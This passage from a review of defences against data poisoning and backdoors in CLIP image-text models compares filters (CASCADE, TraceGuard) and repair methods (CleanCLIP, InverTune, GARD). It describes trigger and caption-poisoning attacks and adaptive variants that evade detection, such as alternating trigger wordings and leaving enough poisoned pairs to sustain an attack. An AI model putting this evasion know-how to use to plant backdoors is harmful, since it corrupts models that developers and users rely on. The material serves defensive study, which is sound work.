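2. The program measures how well the image matches this generated text and how well it matches its own caption. It keeps pairs where the two similarities are close. The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set of probable poison.
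3. For each remaining pair, the program compares the caption with the 100 reference captions. An attacker's captions tend to resemble one another because they all name the same class, so a caption close to the reference set counts as poisoned.

The third step uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the error rate. The developer chooses a limit ε, and a poisoned pair then has at most an ε chance of passing as clean. With 100 reference captions, the program can't accept any pair in this step unless ε is at least 1/101 (about 1%). In a dataset of 3 million pairs with 0.5% poisoned, a 1% error rate would let 150 poisoned pairs through. The guarantee holds only if the reference captions are typical of the attack, but the program is designed to pick the most obvious mismatches.

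Chen and colleagues tested nine backdoors on CC3M at a poison rate of 0.5%. CASCADE had to flag 5.79% of the clean pairs on average to catch every poisoned one. Local-density detection flagged 7.85%, similarity in a pretrained CLIP model 45.84%, and SafeCLIP's sorting 61.93%. CASCADE did worse than local-density detection on BadCLIP's optimised trigger, flagging 15.44% of the clean pairs compared with 8.68%.

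The paper's figures for the rival filters are unreliable. It reports that local-density detection catches all the poison for the Blended trigger while flagging 3.33% of clean pairs. A poisoned pair would then have to score as more suspicious than a clean one at least 96.67% of the time, but the paper gives 84.5%. Three of its scores for SafeCLIP are also identical to those that Huang and colleagues measured at lower poison rates.

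Filtering the data with CASCADE before training reduced the average attack success rate from 80.37% to 0.12%. ImageNet accuracy was 58.17%, compared with 59.69% for a model trained on clean data. With RoCLIP, the average attack success rate was 7.26%, the rate for the BadCLIP attack was 47.20%, and accuracy was 45.11%. These accuracies are far too high for a model trained from scratch for ten passes over CC3M, so the training must have started from a pretrained CLIP model.

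Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimised the trigger to resemble the target class. Two versions of the attack also varied the captions. The attack succeeded 79–90% of the time without the filter and 8–11% of the time with it.

### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* filters the data by looking for signs that many image-caption pairs teach the same false link. Suppose an attacker gives captions about bananas to photos of streets. The images most similar to such a photo have captions about streets, but the captions most similar to its caption belong to pictures of bananas. The poisoned captions may also repeat a phrase that is rare elsewhere. TraceGuard uses a pretrained CLIP model to compute six measurements of this kind and looks for pairs in the top 10% of several rankings. It then refines the selection, for instance by adding other pairs that contain the same rare phrase. The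 developer doesn't know the poison rate, so the amount removed depends on the dataset.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the filter built on a multimodal language model, removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Filtering by similarity in a pretrained CLIP model removed 36.5% of the poisoned examples and 4.6% of the clean ones.

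Only seven of the 19 set-ups attack image-text pretraining, and most of the others attack models that generate text. In five of the seven, filtering by CLIP similarity alone removed 94–100% of the poison and about as much clean data as TraceGuard did. TraceGuard does better against attacks with more plausible image-text pairs, such as BadCLIP++, where it removed all the poison and CLIP similarity removed only 26%.

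Local-density detection caught 7.4% of the poison in these tests, which contradicts both of the other papers. Against the ordinary patch, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, no better than removing pairs at random. The dataset had only 100,000 pairs, so perhaps the first model didn't learn the trigger well enough to isolate the triggered images.

Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups. Against BadCLIP++, TraceGuard reduced the success rate by 88.2 percentage points and accuracy by 2.4, while RoCLIP reduced them by 85.4 and 5.2. Against another attack, both methods reduced the success rate by about 20 points, but RoCLIP lost 59 points of accuracy and TraceGuard lost half a point.

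RoCLIP did better against ToxicTextCLIP, reducing the attack's success rate by 93 points but also lowering accuracy by 18 points. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in *ToxicTextCLIP*, where most attacks got past RoCLIP. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the poisoned pairs in this attack, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would leave 78. Removing every poisoned pair in a separate run reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so a filter can remove most of the poisoned pairs and still leave enough to sustain the attack.

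TraceGuard also fails in several less favourable conditions:

- **Low poison rates.** When the experimenters varied the rate of BadCLIP++, the filter caught none of the poison at any tested rate below 5%. In the main test, it caught everything at a rate that works out at about 0.3%. Nothing in the paper explains the contradiction, and low rates are the ones that matter for web data.
- **A different encoder.** With a slightly different version of CLIP, the share of BadCLIP++ pairs caught fell from 100% to 1%. With a SigLIP encoder, the filter missed all the targeted poisoning.
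- **Adaptive attacks.** One backdoor uses an ordinary word as its trigger. When the attacker alternated between two wordings of the target text, detection fell from 100% to 12.67%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Hiding BadCLIP++ from the filter was less useful, because the changes also cut its success without a defence from 87.40% to 8.07%.
- **Clean data.** TraceGuard removed 5–10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of four sources. In the mixture, it discarded 41% of the pairs from CC3M and about 6% of those from one part of COCO, so it could strip out much of the web data that a developer most wants to keep.

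### What if the trained model is already poisoned?

A trained encoder makes it much easier to detect a mismatch between an image and its caption. SafeCLIP doesn't have one, so at first it has to withhold the image-caption loss from most of the data. In the *TraceGuard* tests, filtering by similarity in a pretrained CLIP model removed 97.4% of the patch backdoor's pairs and less than 5% of the clean ones.

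But that CLIP model was also trained on unchecked web pairs. If an attacker had already planted the same false link in those pairs, the model would score the poisoned images and their captions as a good match. Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in a public model, and a filter built on that model would probably keep the pairs that caused it.

An attacker can optimise a trigger against a clean public encoder, as BadCLIP does. SafeCLIP avoids this by training its encoders from scratch, but they are much worse than a public encoder at recognising mismatched images and captions. Local-density detection needs no trusted model either, and it can be run after its encoder is fully trained. It seems the better compromise for a developer with the budget for two training runs.

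### Would machine-written captions break the link?

A captioning model could write a new caption for every image. This would remove the attacker's text without anyone having to find the poisoned pairs, and it would also erase triggers hidden in captions, such as those in *ToxicTextCLIP*.

CASCADE provides some indirect evidence. The captions that Chen and colleagues generated for poisoned images were very different from the false captions, which suggests that the generated ones described the original pictures. CASCADE's first two steps, which rely on such generated text, alone stopped seven of the nine backdoors completely. Of the other two, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.27% of the time, and a backdoor with true captions succeeded 36.72% of the time.

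Replacing the captions would probably fail in the same two cases. If a photo containing the trigger really shows bananas, an accurate new caption still links the trigger to bananas. If BadCLIP's trigger gives a street photo a banana-like vector, a captioning model that works from that vector may replace the attacker's false caption with another false caption about bananas.

Machine-written captions also lose facts that aren't visible in the picture, such as the name of a person or place. Mixing them with the web captions would preserve those facts but also keep the poison. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on new captions as a defence, and neither did Chen and colleagues or *TraceGuard*. A simple, direct test would be to write new captions for a million pairs that include known poison, then train a model on them from scratch.

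### Repairing a trained model

Repair suits a developer who has downloaded a finished model and can't inspect its training data. CleanCLIP continues training the model on clean image-caption pairs, using the ordinary contrastive loss and a single-modality loss. The clean pairs don't reinforce the false link, and the single-modality loss regroups images and captions by their own content, which helps break up the cluster of triggered images.

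The same two losses can strengthen a backdoor if the training data is still poisoned, because the single-modality loss clusters the triggered images. Huang and colleagues could add this loss safely because they had already filtered out most of the poisoned data.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares CleanCLIP with three newer methods. One, Perturb and Recover, disturbs the model's vectors and then restores its performance with clean pairs. Another, InverTune, searches for a patch that pushes many images into one class and treats that class as the attacker's target. It then reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

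Without trying to identify the target, GARD finds two changes to each clean image that move the image's vector as far as possible: a faint pattern over the whole picture and a 32-by-32-pixel patch. It then trains the encoder to give both altered images the original image's vector, while the contrastive loss keeps images matched with their captions.

The table shows the remaining attack success rates for two optimised triggers. BadCLIP uses a small patch. BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image, and its attacker also controls the training.

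| Repair | BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | BadVision, ViT-B/32 | BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | BadVision, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.56% | 99.38% | 84.71% |
| Contrastive loss on clean pairs | 89.61% | 38.14% | 89.68% | 11.49% |
| CleanCLIP | 77.48% | 18.35% | 19.97% | 28.74% |
| Perturb and Recover | 19.59% | 11.81% | 2.50% | 2.10% |
| InverTune | 4.70% | 55.70% | 6.06% | 33.45% |
| GARD | 0.82% | 0.63% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

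InverTune looks for a patch, so it does badly against BadVision, which uses a pattern over the whole image. When Wang and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a whole-image pattern, InverTune identified the target as "screen" instead of "banana". GARD needs both of its altered images, one with a patch and one with a whole-image pattern, for a similar reason. When GARD used only the whole-image pattern, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.84% of the time, and when it used only the patch, BadVision succeeded 36.63% of the time.

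The amount and type of clean data also matter. In the table, CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover used 500,000 pairs from CC3M, while GARD used 20,000 labelled images from ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 images, BadCLIP's attack success rate on ViT-B/32 stayed above 99% after CleanCLIP and after Perturb and Recover. With only 1,000 images, GARD left BadVision's success rate at 87.59%. GARD's accuracy of 53–62% is probably inflated, because its developers measured it on ImageNet, the same dataset that supplied its clean images.

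The adaptive tests of GARD are more convincing than most adaptive tests of pretraining defences. The attacker controlled the training and either simulated the repair or tried to hide the weaknesses that GARD searches for. These attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time before the repair and less than 1% afterwards. However, GARD's developers designed the attacks, so someone else might find a better one.

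The *GARD* experiments cover six backdoor attacks but no targeted poisoning. In targeted poisoning, a chosen photo takes the place of the trigger, and adding a small patch or faint pattern to other images is unlikely to reproduce it. CleanCLIP didn't reduce targeted poisoning at all in the small *TraceGuard* test. Filtering could remove the poisoned pairs before training, so it seems the better choice against this attack.

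### What each approach needs, and whether they combine

| Approach | Clean data | Trusted model | What the developer must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, OTCCLIP | None | None | Training method |
| Semantic Shield | None beyond its encoder's original training | Image encoder and language model | Training method |
| Local-density detection | None | None | Dataset and two training runs |
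| CASCADE, TraceGuard | None | CLIP, plus a captioning model for CASCADE | Dataset |
| Machine-written captions | None | Captioning model | Dataset |
| CleanCLIP and later repairs | 20,000–500,000 examples in the *GARD* tests | None | Finished model |

These approaches act at different stages, so a developer could combine several. Huang and colleagues tested one combination, density filtering followed by training with a single-modality loss, and it worked better than filtering alone. They also suggest training with RoCLIP or SafeCLIP on the filtered data, but tested neither in that comparison.

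Combining defences should help most when they fail on different attacks. CLIP similarity and SafeCLIP both detect mismatches between images and captions, so a backdoor with true captions could get past both. Local-density detection catches many of those pairs, so it is a more promising filter to use with SafeCLIP. Filtering first might also leave too few poisoned pairs to form their own category in SafeCLIP. Testing this on CC3M would take two training runs per attack, or a little over 200 GPU-hours.
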